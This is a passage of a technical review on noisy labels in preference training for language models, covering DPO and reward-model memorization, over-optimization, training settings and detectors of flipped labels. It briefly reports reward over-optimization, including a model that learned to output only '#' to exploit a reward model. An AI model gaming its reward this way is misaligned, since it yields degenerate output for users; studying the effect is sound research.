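If models learned only what makes a response good, they would mostly have to memorize wrong or ambiguous labels. A model that learns a shortcut also has to memorize correct labels that contradict the shortcut, but it can fit wrong labels that agree with it without memorizing them.

Suppose the longer response is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, 10% of the labels are flipped at random, and a model has learned only to prefer longer responses.

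| | Longer response chosen, model agrees | Shorter response chosen, model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 630 | 270 |
| Flipped label | 30 | 70 |

The model can fit the 340 labels in the right-hand column only by memorizing them. Most of these labels are correct, but 70 (21%) are wrong, which is twice the rate among all labels. The model agrees with the other 30 of the 100 flipped labels from the start.

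These proportions are only an illustration, because real reward models learn much more than length. Verhoeven and colleagues did not check which labels were wrong, so their results can't show what share of the memorized pairs had flipped labels. The results do show that memorization depends on what the model learned first. Removing every memorized pair could discard many of the examples that would teach a model when a short answer or a refusal is better.

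### Following flipped pairs through training

The most direct test of early learning in DPO would be to flip a known set of labels and track the model's agreement with the flipped labels over several epochs. Du and colleagues did this for addition, but no one appears to have published such a test for DPO on a large language model.

Several teams have come close to measuring memorization of flipped labels. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, but reported win rates and accuracy on clean pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses more realistic noise, in which the chance of a flip depends on the features of the pair, and also measures win rates and accuracy on a clean test set. These results show how much the flips hurt the model, but not whether it came to agree with the flipped labels.

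Chen, Malladi and colleagues tracked the training pairs in their five-epoch DPO run. The share that the model ranked as labeled did not rise substantially until long after the validation loss was lowest. This is consistent with late memorization, but the pairs that changed late include correct labels as well as wrong ones, and a change in ranking is a stricter test than a positive margin.

When Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. Learning a general rule would not explain a sudden drop at that point, so the models must have retained something about the individual pairs from the previous pass. However, the average loss doesn't distinguish correctly labeled pairs from mislabeled ones.

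The missing experiment would take fairly little extra computation, because DPO already calculates every pair's margin during training, but it would need a second set of flipped pairs that the model never trains on. In the idealized calculation for DPO with 20% flips, the margins of both sets first fall toward −1.39. If the training margins then rise while the held-out margins stay negative, the model is memorizing. If both rise, it is losing the general pattern or learning a mistake that the two sets share.

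### How much training data survives in the final model

A memorized pair can affect a DPO model directly, because DPO trains the language model on the pair's text. In RLHF, the pair trains only the reward model, and the language model receives only scores for its own responses. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, compared how much training text the language model memorizes under each method. They counted an example as memorized if the model reproduced its continuation almost exactly but a control model not trained on it did not.

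One study used about 3,500 synthetic Python programs. When the programs were used to train the reward model, the language model later reproduced 0.9% of them. With IPO, which, like its close relative DPO, learns directly from preferences, models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters reproduced 18.2% and 19.5%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning led to a similar rate of 17.6%.

The comparison isn't exact because the RLHF and IPO experiments used different base models, and the team did not test DPO itself. The gap was much smaller for a second kind of data, invented file paths containing people's names. IPO models reproduced 0.6% of these and the RLHF model reproduced none.

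Reproducing text is also different from memorizing a label. If a reward model memorizes a flipped label, the wrong score affects reinforcement learning only if the language model writes something similar enough to receive it, so some isolated mistakes may have no effect. No one has tested this with flipped labels.

Language models pick up patterns shared by many of the reward model's training examples much more easily than they pick up individual examples. When Pappu and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, their language model ended up writing only "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the training programs, all of which had positive labels, and the team suspects that the reward model had learned to reward comments in general. The language model reproduced almost none of the individual programs.

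## Epochs, learning rate and other training settings

Longer training gives a model more chances to fit individual labels. A late drop in quality can have at least three causes: the model memorizes wrong labels, memorizes correct ones, or over-optimizes. These causes are hard to separate in most published experiments on training length because nobody had identified the wrong labels in the datasets.

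### How to tell the causes apart

Memorizing a correct label can also do harm, because the peculiar features a model uses to fit one pair can affect the model's answers to other prompts.

Over-optimization can happen without either kind of memorization and without any human mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They used the gold model to label training data for a second reward model and to measure the true quality of the results. Optimizing too hard for the second model's scores can lower the gold model's scores.

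The most informative comparison trains the same model twice on the same pairs in the same order, once with correct labels and once with a known share of them flipped. Wrong labels can't cause a decline in the first run. A lower win rate in the second run could come from memorization or just from slower training, because flipped pairs cancel correct ones. If flipped pairs only slow training, each epoch with 20% flips has about the same effect as 0.6 epochs with correct labels, and the second run should follow the same curve more slowly. The win rates below are invented to show how the two cases differ.

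| Epoch | Correct labels | 20% flips, cancellation only | 20% flips, harmful memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| 3 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| 4 | 68 | 68 | 58 |
| 5 | 63 | 70 | 52 |

If the flipped labels only cancel out some of the correct ones, the flipped run peaks later than the clean run but just as high. If memorizing the flipped labels also does harm, the flipped run peaks lower and declines sooner than slower learning alone would explain. If the clean run declines too, the loss on held-out pairs can help identify the cause. Memorizing correct labels tends to raise that loss, whereas over-optimization can lower the win rate while the loss is still falling.

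No one appears to have published this comparison for DPO with enough epochs to see a decline. The nearest equivalent concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a math problem. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model complete each partial solution eight times and labeled the latest step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. This method mislabels some steps, because the model sometimes repairs an earlier error and sometimes fails even after correct steps. A reward model trained on the raw labels quickly overfitted. When the team softened the labels near the first apparent error and adjusted them for the labeling model's skill, performance improved steadily throughout training.

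This result is consistent with wrong labels causing the decline, but soft labels also limit how confidently a model can fit correct labels. The errors weren't random, so the result may not carry over to randomly flipped preference pairs.

### A decline before the first epoch ends

If a model gets worse before it has seen any pair twice, repetition can't be the reason. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observed such a decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, where they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of $\beta$ and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones at several points during training and at the end.

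When $\beta$ allowed the model to move far from the reference model, the win rate was highest after about 25% of the epoch and then fell. At a batch size of 128, that is about 180 steps, and the learning rate rose during the first 150. By then the model had seen about 23,000 of the roughly 92,000 pairs, each only once. It could have memorized some labels after seeing them once, but over-optimization is the more natural explanation for the decline.

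The win rate depended closely on how far the model had moved. The usual measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the trained model writes. With $d$ for its square root, the win rates roughly followed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for reinforcement learning:

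$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The curve rises to a peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. A parabola in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the single peak.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the loss doesn't fully determine the model's probabilities. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two pairs: one prefers the first answer to the second, and the other prefers the second to the first. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. That can mean 50% each, or almost nothing for both and nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has rated. In either case the model has memorized neither label, although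 one of them may well be a mistake.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the early decline as a sign that over-optimization is intrinsic to learning from preferences. The next results show that the decline doesn't always come so early.

### What a second and third epoch do

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model of the same name, gives the strongest warning against repeating data. It says that reward models memorize so much that a second epoch on the same data causes "catastrophic collapse in performance". Cohere therefore trained its reward model in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs for one epoch and then on about 350,000 high-quality pairs. The report gives no figures for the collapse, and the role of wrong labels is unclear. A second epoch doesn't always have this effect. Verhoeven and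 colleagues trained their reward models for three epochs and found few strongly memorized pairs.

DPO has produced the opposite result. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback for one to three epochs. The model had perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch, but training for three epochs produced the best model.

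Perfect accuracy means that the model's rankings matched every label, presumably including the wrong ones. Memorization must explain much of this, since DPO models usually match far fewer labels on new pairs. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, for example, a smaller model trained on UltraFeedback matched only about two thirds of clean test labels. The Zephyr result is therefore good evidence that a model trained with DPO at ordinary settings can memorize labels while its benchmark scores improve.

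In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also used UltraFeedback and measured the win rate against the starting model after every epoch. With standard DPO, the win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly for every model they tried.

Their own method, PEPO, avoided the drop. It divides the pairs among several copies of the model and favors responses to which all the copies assign high probability. With two or three copies, depending on the model, the win rate rose and then stayed level. Dividing the pairs should in principle also limit the damage from a memorized label, because each pair influences only one copy. But each copy also takes fewer steps per epoch. With three copies, six epochs of PEPO give each copy as many steps as two epochs of DPO, so fewer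 training steps may explain part of the advantage.

The most detailed figures on epochs come from Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*. RainbowPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for response length, among other changes. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model ArmoRM ranked five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

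| Epochs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.36 | 39.32 | 1,717 |
| 2 | 50.88 | 47.34 | 1,912 |
| 3 | 51.66 | 47.92 | 1,878 |
| 4 | 50.61 | 47.02 | 1,874 |

Only the gain from the second epoch is clear in Zhao and colleagues' results, although they call three epochs best. Each length-controlled figure has a standard error of almost 0.8 points, so the differences between two, three and four epochs could be due to chance. The team had also tuned the other settings for three epochs. In a separate comparison, a one-epoch run of RainbowPO reached 48.08.

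Standard DPO scored 37.95 after one epoch and 43.65 after three, with some settings adjusted for the longer run. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, rose only from 47.96 to 48.40. The best number of epochs therefore depends on the loss as well as the data.

The best evidence on labels known to be flipped comes from Luo and colleagues, who reported win rates after one and two epochs. The second epoch added 12.2 points with no labels flipped, 12.3 with 10% flipped, 11.6 with 20% and 8.1 with 30%, so a second pass over the wrong labels didn't make these models worse. But $\beta$ was only 0.01 and training stopped after two epochs, probably before most flipped pairs could reach a positive margin.

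### Why the results disagree

The DPO experiments differ in several settings at once.

| Study | Source of labels | β | Peak learning rate | Judge | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | People | Seven values | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | GPT-4 | A quarter of an epoch, at low β |
| Tunstall and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | GPT-4 | Three epochs, the longest run |
| Barla and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵, with adapters | Llama-3-70B | After the first few epochs |
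| Zhao and colleagues | ArmoRM | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B | Three epochs rather than one |

The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast between the first two rows. Zephyr trained on 64,000 pairs with a batch size of 32, which is about 2,000 steps per epoch and 6,000 in total. The Pythia models had the same peak learning rate but performed best after 180 steps, so Zephyr trained for more than 30 times as many steps. The two studies used different models and data, and the Pythia models peaked early when a low $\beta$ let them drift far from the reference model.

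GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels and also graded Zephyr's answers on MT-Bench. If GPT-4 tends to favor a certain kind of bad answer, a model that learns to give such answers will score higher, so the test can't detect harm from mistakes that the labeler and the judge share. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding a second judge, Llama-3-70B. With that judge, DPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate after three epochs (60.13%) than after one (55.46%).

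Longer responses can also hide a decline in quality. The average response from Zhao and colleagues' DPO model grew from 1,989 characters after one epoch to 2,284 after three. The length-controlled win rate also rose, so length doesn't explain the whole gain, but if a study reports only raw win rates, readers could mistake longer responses for better ones.

The second and third rows may not conflict. Both are for runs on UltraFeedback with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and in both, results improved beyond the first epoch. The Zephyr runs lasted three epochs, which may have been too short for a decline to appear.

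### Why the lowest evaluation loss is a poor place to stop

Early stopping usually keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. In experiments by Barla and colleagues, this method picked a worse checkpoint than selecting by win rate did, and checkpoints with higher evaluation loss tended to have better win rates.

One reason is that the loss penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose a model favors the labeled response in 70% of held-out pairs, and every margin is either 1 or −1. The average loss is 0.61. After more training, it favors the labeled response in 72%, with margins of 2 or −2. The loss is now 0.69, about the same as before any training, although the model ranks more pairs correctly and its average margin is larger.

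Wrong labels among the held-out pairs make this worse. If 20% of them are flipped, the held-out loss starts to rise once the margins pass the balance point of 1.39, even if the model ranks every pair correctly. Barla and colleagues also took their evaluation pairs from UltraFeedback, so they presumably contain the same kinds of error as the training data.

The test loss can also keep improving while the win rate falls. This happened in experiments by Chen, Malladi and colleagues, where stopping at the lowest loss would have been too late. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relation between win rates and either the loss or the share of pairs that a model ranked as labeled (its accuracy). With IPO, models with higher win rates also had higher accuracy, but only because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict the win rate.

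A small set of carefully checked pairs would remove one of these problems, the wrong labels in the evaluation data. If accuracy on such a set falls during training, the model is losing some general ability, regardless of its training loss. The set needn't be huge, but if it is too small, it will miss real changes in accuracy. Suppose it has 300 pairs, and the model switches which response it prefers on 10% of them between two checkpoints. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so only a change of about 4 points or more would be distinguishable from noise. With 1,000 pairs, a change of about 2 points would be enough.

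Checked pairs can't show everything:

- Accuracy can stay nearly level while the responses get worse, as it did when Luo and colleagues added label flips.
- If the model fits each wrong label through features of that pair alone, its accuracy on other pairs won't change. Detecting this requires known flips in the training set.
- People agree most easily on obvious pairs. A set that contains only pairs with unanimous labels will say little about the close ones.

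Judging new responses is more direct, and doing so once per epoch is practical for an 8-billion-parameter model. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, an epoch of DPO on a model of this size took about 3.6 hours. Generating and judging responses to 805 prompts took about half an hour on the faster of their two types of processor, even with PEPO's slower sampling. Their reason for ruling out early stopping, that nobody can monitor response quality during training, therefore does not seem to hold. The prompts used to choose a checkpoint should differ from those used to report its final score, because the choice favors checkpoints that scored well by luck.

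### Learning rate and number of steps

The number of epochs means little without the learning rate. If $u_t$ is the direction of the update at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, training for $T$ steps moves the parameters from $\theta_0$ to

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

As long as the updates point in similar directions, the distance the model's weights move during training is roughly proportional to $\eta T$, the learning rate times the number of steps. Training for 1,000 steps at $10^{-6}$ therefore moves the model about as far as 2,000 steps at $5\times10^{-7}$. Doubling the learning rate also halves the number of steps covered by Im and Li's theorem on tolerance to noise.

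This equivalence applies to how far the model moves along the shared pattern, not to memorization. Every step moves the model along that pattern, but a single pair contributes to its own peculiar features only once per epoch. Its total influence on those features is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. The table compares three runs with a batch size of 100.

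| Pairs | Epochs | Learning rate | Steps | Movement along the shared pattern | Influence of each pair on its own features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

All three runs move equally far along the shared pattern, but in the second and third runs each pair has ten times as much influence on its own features. Training for only one epoch therefore doesn't prevent memorization if the learning rate is high enough. Using more distinct pairs reduces memorization for the same movement along the shared pattern. The calculation ignores changes in the pairs' weights, which would make the influence of repeated passes grow more slowly for labels the model already agrees with.

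Memorization in the first epoch is also easy to miss. Training software usually records the loss on each pair just before the model trains on it. During the first epoch, this is in effect a held-out loss, because the model hasn't trained on the pair yet. From the second epoch on, the loss also reflects what the model has memorized about the pair. Training accuracy can therefore jump at the start of the second epoch even if the model memorized the labels during the first, and the signs of a wrong label may become clearer at the same point.

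The rule that only $\eta T$ matters breaks down in other ways too:

- **Large steps.** The loss surface curves, so a step that is too large overshoots, and many small steps in its place would not.
- **Random variation.** The part of the update that depends on which pairs happen to be in a batch partly cancels over time, so it grows with $\eta\sqrt{T}$. Four times the learning rate for a quarter of the steps keeps $\eta T$ the same but doubles this random movement.
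- **Adaptive optimizers.** Adam and similar methods divide each gradient by its recent typical size. When the weights of well-fitted pairs shrink, the steps don't shrink in proportion.
- **Schedules.** Most runs raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later. A checkpoint saved after the first of three epochs still has a high learning rate, while a one-epoch run has already brought it down, so the two models can differ.

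The learning rate schedule can affect results considerably. Zhao and colleagues list two three-epoch runs of DPO with the same $\beta$ (0.01) and learning rate ($3\times10^{-7}$). The learning rate rose over the first 10% of one run and over the first 150 steps of the other, and their length-controlled win rates were 41.88% and 43.65%, respectively. This 1.8-point gap is larger than any difference between two, three and four epochs of RainbowPO.

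When Gao, Li and colleagues trained on pairs sorted from easy to difficult, changing the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed the decline. This suggests that the decline depended on which pairs the model had reached rather than on how far its weights had moved. No published experiment appears to have varied the learning rate on preference pairs with known flips. The most useful experiment would keep $\eta T$ fixed and vary the number of epochs, because the calculation above predicts that general learning would stay the same while memorization changed.

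### The strength of the penalty

Lowering $\beta$ should reduce memorization but increase over-optimization. With a lower $\beta$, the same movement away from the reference model produces smaller margins, so the model fits individual labels less closely. But the pairs also keep most of their weight for longer, so they continue to push the model away from the reference model.

The second effect appeared in the Pythia experiments. Lower values of $\beta$ led to a larger KL divergence by the end of training, and the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The optimizer probably contributed to the larger divergence. A lower $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient, which would slow plain gradient descent, but the team used RMSProp, which largely cancels such differences in scale. IPO, which has a finite target margin, stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same $\beta$ and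 was less prone to over-optimization.

Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a larger $\beta$ did not reduce the damage from known label noise. They measured win rates, so the prediction about memorization remains untested.

Values of $\beta$ can be compared only between runs that use the same loss. Zhao and colleagues used 0.01 for standard DPO and 10 for versions that divide each response's log-probability by its length. For a 400-token response, 10 divided by the length is 0.025, which is only 2.5 times the standard DPO setting.

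### Batch size, adapters and model size

In plain gradient descent, one pair's influence on a single update is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Cohere trained first on lower-quality pairs, with a batch size of 1,024 and a peak learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$, and then on high-quality pairs, with a batch size of 16 and a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. The learning rate was about 13 times lower in the second stage, but the batch was 64 times smaller, so each pair had nearly five times as much influence by this measure. This factor is only a rough guide because adaptive optimizers weaken the relation. Still, a wrong label could do more harm in the second stage than in the first, so it makes sense that Cohere moved pairs to the first stage when its reward models contradicted the human label.

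These figures come from one recipe and don't isolate the effect of batch size. Liu and Lu expect small batches to make it harder for a network to fit wrong labels early in training, but no one appears to have tested this on preference pairs where the flipped labels are known.

Low-rank adapters limit what training can change by freezing the original model and training small added matrices. Barla and colleagues trained adapters of rank 16, which added 0.5–1.5% to the number of parameters, and standard DPO still over-optimized. Capacity was hardly a constraint on memorization, since even 0.5% of 8 billion is 40 million parameters, while UltraFeedback has about 64,000 labels with two possible values each. The learning rate was 20 times that of Zephyr, but the model did not necessarily move 20 times as far per step, because adapters change it in a different way. A fair test of whether adapters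 reduce memorization would train the same model with and without them on the same flipped pairs and compare the results at equal KL divergence, but no such test appears to exist.

Larger models over-optimized less in the Pythia experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. Smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that often predicts the label. If memorized labels had caused the early decline, the larger models should arguably have declined more, since they have more capacity to memorize. This is another reason to attribute the decline to over-optimization.

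In experiments with known label flips, the main evidence on model size comes from Im and Li's persona tests. The larger model tolerated more noise, but the tests do not show whether this was because it memorized fewer of the flipped pairs or because memorizing them had less effect on everything else.

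## Detecting wrong labels from loss trajectories

Developers rarely know which preference pairs in their data have flipped labels. If a model learns the correct labels first, the loss on flipped pairs should fall later than the loss on other pairs, and developers could use that delay to find wrong labels without rereading the responses. Researchers have used this idea in image and text classification for years, but it has worked less well on preference pairs so far. In one test on a language model, using data with known flips, a detector found about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped.

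### Signals developed for classification

The simplest signal is an example's loss at a single point in training. Small-loss selection trains only on the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of examples with the lowest current loss, where $\varepsilon$ is the estimated noise rate. In co-teaching, a 2018 version, two networks train side by side and each selects the other's training examples, so a network is less likely to reinforce its own early mistakes.

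A mixture model can estimate the noise rate from the losses. It treats them as a blend of two distributions, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels:

$$p(\ell) = (1-\varepsilon)\,f_{\text{correct}}(\ell) + \varepsilon\,f_{\text{wrong}}(\ell)$$

Once a program has fitted the curves and ε to the observed losses, the probability that an example with loss $\ell$ has a wrong label is $\varepsilon f_{\text{wrong}}(\ell)/p(\ell)$.

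Other signals use the loss trajectory. A forgetting event occurs when a network predicts an example's recorded label at one checkpoint and a different label at the next. If $a_i^t$ is 1 when the prediction for example $i$ matches the label at checkpoint $t$ and 0 when it doesn't, the number of forgetting events is

$$F_i = \sum_t a_i^t\,(1 - a_i^{t+1})$$

Mislabeled images tend to have many of these events. Images that the network never learns count as the most forgotten of all.

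The area under the margin averages the network's preference for the recorded label $y_i$ over $T$ checkpoints:

$$\text{AUM}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_{y_i}^t - \max_{k \ne y_i} z_k^t\Big)$$

Here $z_k^t$ is the network's score for class $k$. A wrong label gets a low average because the network scores another class higher for much of the training. To choose a cutoff, the method assigns a few examples to an invented extra class. Their labels are certainly wrong, so their averages show what values to expect from wrong labels in that run.

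Dataset cartography (2020) records the mean and standard deviation, across training epochs, of the probability a model gives the recorded label. It classes examples with a high mean and small spread as easy to learn, those with a low mean and small spread as hard to learn, and those with a large spread as ambiguous. Wrong labels often end up in the hard-to-learn group.

### What changes with preference pairs

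A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the margin $m$ replaces the difference between class scores, and the probability of the recorded label is $\sigma(m)$. The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, always falls as the margin rises, so sorting pairs by increasing loss is the same as sorting them by decreasing margin.

| Signal | Version for preference pairs |
|---|---|
| Small-loss selection | Keep the share $1-\varepsilon$ of pairs with the highest margins |
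| Two-component mixture | Fit two distributions to the margins |
| Forgetting events | Count how often a positive margin drops to zero or below |
| Area under the margin | Average the margin over the checkpoints |
| Dataset cartography | Take the mean and standard deviation of $\sigma(m)$ |

Having only one alternative makes correction easier, since anyone who knows that a label is wrong also knows the right one. It also simplifies the mixture model. Swapping a pair's label turns a margin of $m$ into $-m$. If the flips are random and the model hasn't trained on the pairs, the margins of flipped pairs are therefore a mirror image of those of correct pairs. Suppose the margins of correct pairs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Those of flipped pairs then have mean $-\mu$ and the same standard deviation, and Bayes' rule gives

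$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid m)}{P(\text{flipped}\mid m)} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + \frac{2\mu m}{s^2}$$

If 20% of the pairs are flipped and $\mu = s = 1$, a pair with a margin of −0.69 is equally likely to be flipped or correct. Flagging every pair below that margin would flag 62% of the flipped pairs and 4.5% of the correct ones, so 77% of the flagged pairs would be flipped.

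Real preference models separate the two groups less well, and having only two possible labels then makes wrong ones harder to detect. In a ten-class problem, a network that misclassifies an image will usually still disagree with a random wrong label. In a preference pair, a model that picks the worse response agrees with a flipped label and disagrees with a correct one. Suppose a model picks the better response in 65% of new pairs and 200 of 1,000 labels are flipped. It disagrees with 130 of the flipped labels and 280 of the correct ones, so only 32% of the labels it disagrees with are wrong.

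Preference data also cannot accommodate an invented extra class. Developers could instead flip a few hundred labels on purpose and use the margins of those examples for comparison, but flipping a label that was already wrong corrects it. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, about 20% of the flips would be corrections.

### Three pairs at five checkpoints

The margins below are invented. They follow the pattern that early learning and late memorization would produce.

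| Pair | Checkpoint 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Flipped | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

At first the model applies what it has learned from other pairs, and the flipped pair's margin falls. After the third checkpoint, the model memorizes the wrong label. The signals give very different pictures of the same three pairs:

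| Signal | Correct | Flipped | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last checkpoint | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Mean margin, all five checkpoints | 1.46 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Mean margin, first three checkpoints | 0.90 | −0.57 | 0.07 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean probability of the label | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation of that probability | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The flipped pair has a lower final loss than the ambiguous one, so small-loss selection at the end of training would keep the wrong label and might discard a harmless pair. The mean over the first three checkpoints separates the two pairs clearly, but the mean over all five barely does, because the late rise cancels the early dip.

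Counting forgetting events would flag the ambiguous pair instead of the flipped one. The ambiguous pair's margin hovers around zero and drops back below it twice, while the flipped pair's margin crosses zero only once, on the way up. Cartography's categories are also misleading here, because they treat a large spread as a sign of ambiguity. The flipped pair has the largest spread, and the ambiguous pair has the smallest.

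A detector based on early margins needs a cutoff for which checkpoints count as early. Adding the fourth checkpoint would raise the flipped pair's mean from −0.57 to −0.33, and adding the fifth would raise it to 0.04. In a real run, the right cutoff depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and $\beta$, and it differs between pairs. Using only the first checkpoint is also a poor choice, because the margins are still small and random variation can easily reorder them.

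### How PLC-DPO and RW-DPO score a pair

Two methods from August and October 2026 score each pair during DPO training. Both first standardize the margin, because margins grow as training proceeds and the model reaches different pairs at different times. A margin of −0.3 can be extreme at step 100 and ordinary at step 1,000.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, keep a running average $\bar m$ and standard deviation $s_m$ of the margins in recent batches, and compute

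$$z = \frac{m - \bar m}{s_m}$$

They convert $z$ into scores for three states, called clean, flip and tie:

$$\ell_{\text{clean}} = \log \pi_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ell_{\text{flip}} = \log \pi_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \ell_{\text{tie}} = \log \pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

The $\pi$ terms are fixed starting weights for the three states, and the default settings are $\tau_1 = 0.55$ and $\tau_2 = 1.15$. Taking the exponential of each score and dividing by their sum gives three weights that add up to one. With equal starting weights, chosen here for simplicity, they would be:

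| Standardized margin $z$ | Clean | Flip | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.3 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, divides the margin by a measure of spread but doesn't subtract the average:

$$z = \frac{m}{\hat s}, \qquad \hat s = 1.4826 \times \text{median}\,\big|m - \text{median}(m)\big|$$

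The median makes $\hat s$ insensitive to a few extreme margins, and the constant makes $\hat s$ equal to the standard deviation if the margins follow a bell curve. In the main language-model runs, RW-DPO computed $\hat s$ from the 2,000 most recent margins and flagged a pair if $z$ was below −0.85.

Each pair also gets a reliability weight $w$, which enters the probability of the recorded label:

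$$P(\text{recorded label}) = w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

A weight of 1 means full trust in the label, 0.5 means the label carries no information, and 0 means the label is certainly reversed. A penalty on lower weights keeps $w$ at exactly 1 for every pair above the cutoff. Below the cutoff, $w$ falls as the model's disagreement with the label grows. With the settings used for the language model, $w$ couldn't fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO nearly ignored some labels but never reversed one.

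Subtracting the average can change whether a method treats a pair as mislabeled. Suppose recent margins have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a pair has a margin of 0.2. The model ranks this pair's responses in the labeled order, but by a smaller margin than for most pairs. PLC-DPO standardizes the margin to −0.8, which gives a flip weight of 0.85 with equal starting weights. RW-DPO does not subtract the average, so it standardizes the margin to 0.2 and leaves the pair unchanged.

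This probably explains part of the large gap between RW-DPO and PLC-DPO in simulations by Luo and colleagues. They fitted linear preference models to data in which 5% or 10% of the labels were flipped, all on pairs with a clear winner (a true margin of at least 3.5 in either direction). RW-DPO found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped. PLC-DPO found 99% of the flips, but only 35% of the pairs it flagged were actually flipped, because it also flagged 15% of the clean pairs. PLC-DPO doesn't make yes-or-no decisions, so the team counted a pair as flagged when "flip" had the largest weight.

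### Accuracy on known flips

Cho and colleagues measured accuracy on a language model using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 20% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO reached 0.731 over the course of training. The average flip weight was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for unflipped pairs.

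The result was much worse in another test, which flipped the labels of what Cho and colleagues call hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.29 with 5% flips, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. At 5% and 10%, flipped pairs looked more trustworthy than unflipped ones. That would happen if the model's preferences tended to be the opposite of the hard pairs' original labels, because flipping those labels would make them match. The choice of which labels to flip can therefore affect the result more than the choice of detector.

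In the hard-pair test, the flip weights averaged 0.265 when only 5% of the labels were flipped, so they are not estimates of the noise rate either. Cho and colleagues warn against using the weights to audit the dataset, since the weights only determine how training treats each pair.

Luo and colleagues report how many flips RW-DPO flagged in their UltraFeedback experiments, using the weights from the second epoch:

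| Flipped labels | Flipped pairs flagged | Unflipped pairs flagged | Flags that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

The detector is about equally sensitive at all three noise rates (10%, 20% and 30%). A larger share of its flags is correct at 30% mainly because there are more flipped labels. Random flagging would be correct at a rate equal to the noise rate, so the detector's advantage over chance shrinks from a factor of 2.4 at 10% noise to 1.7 at 30%.

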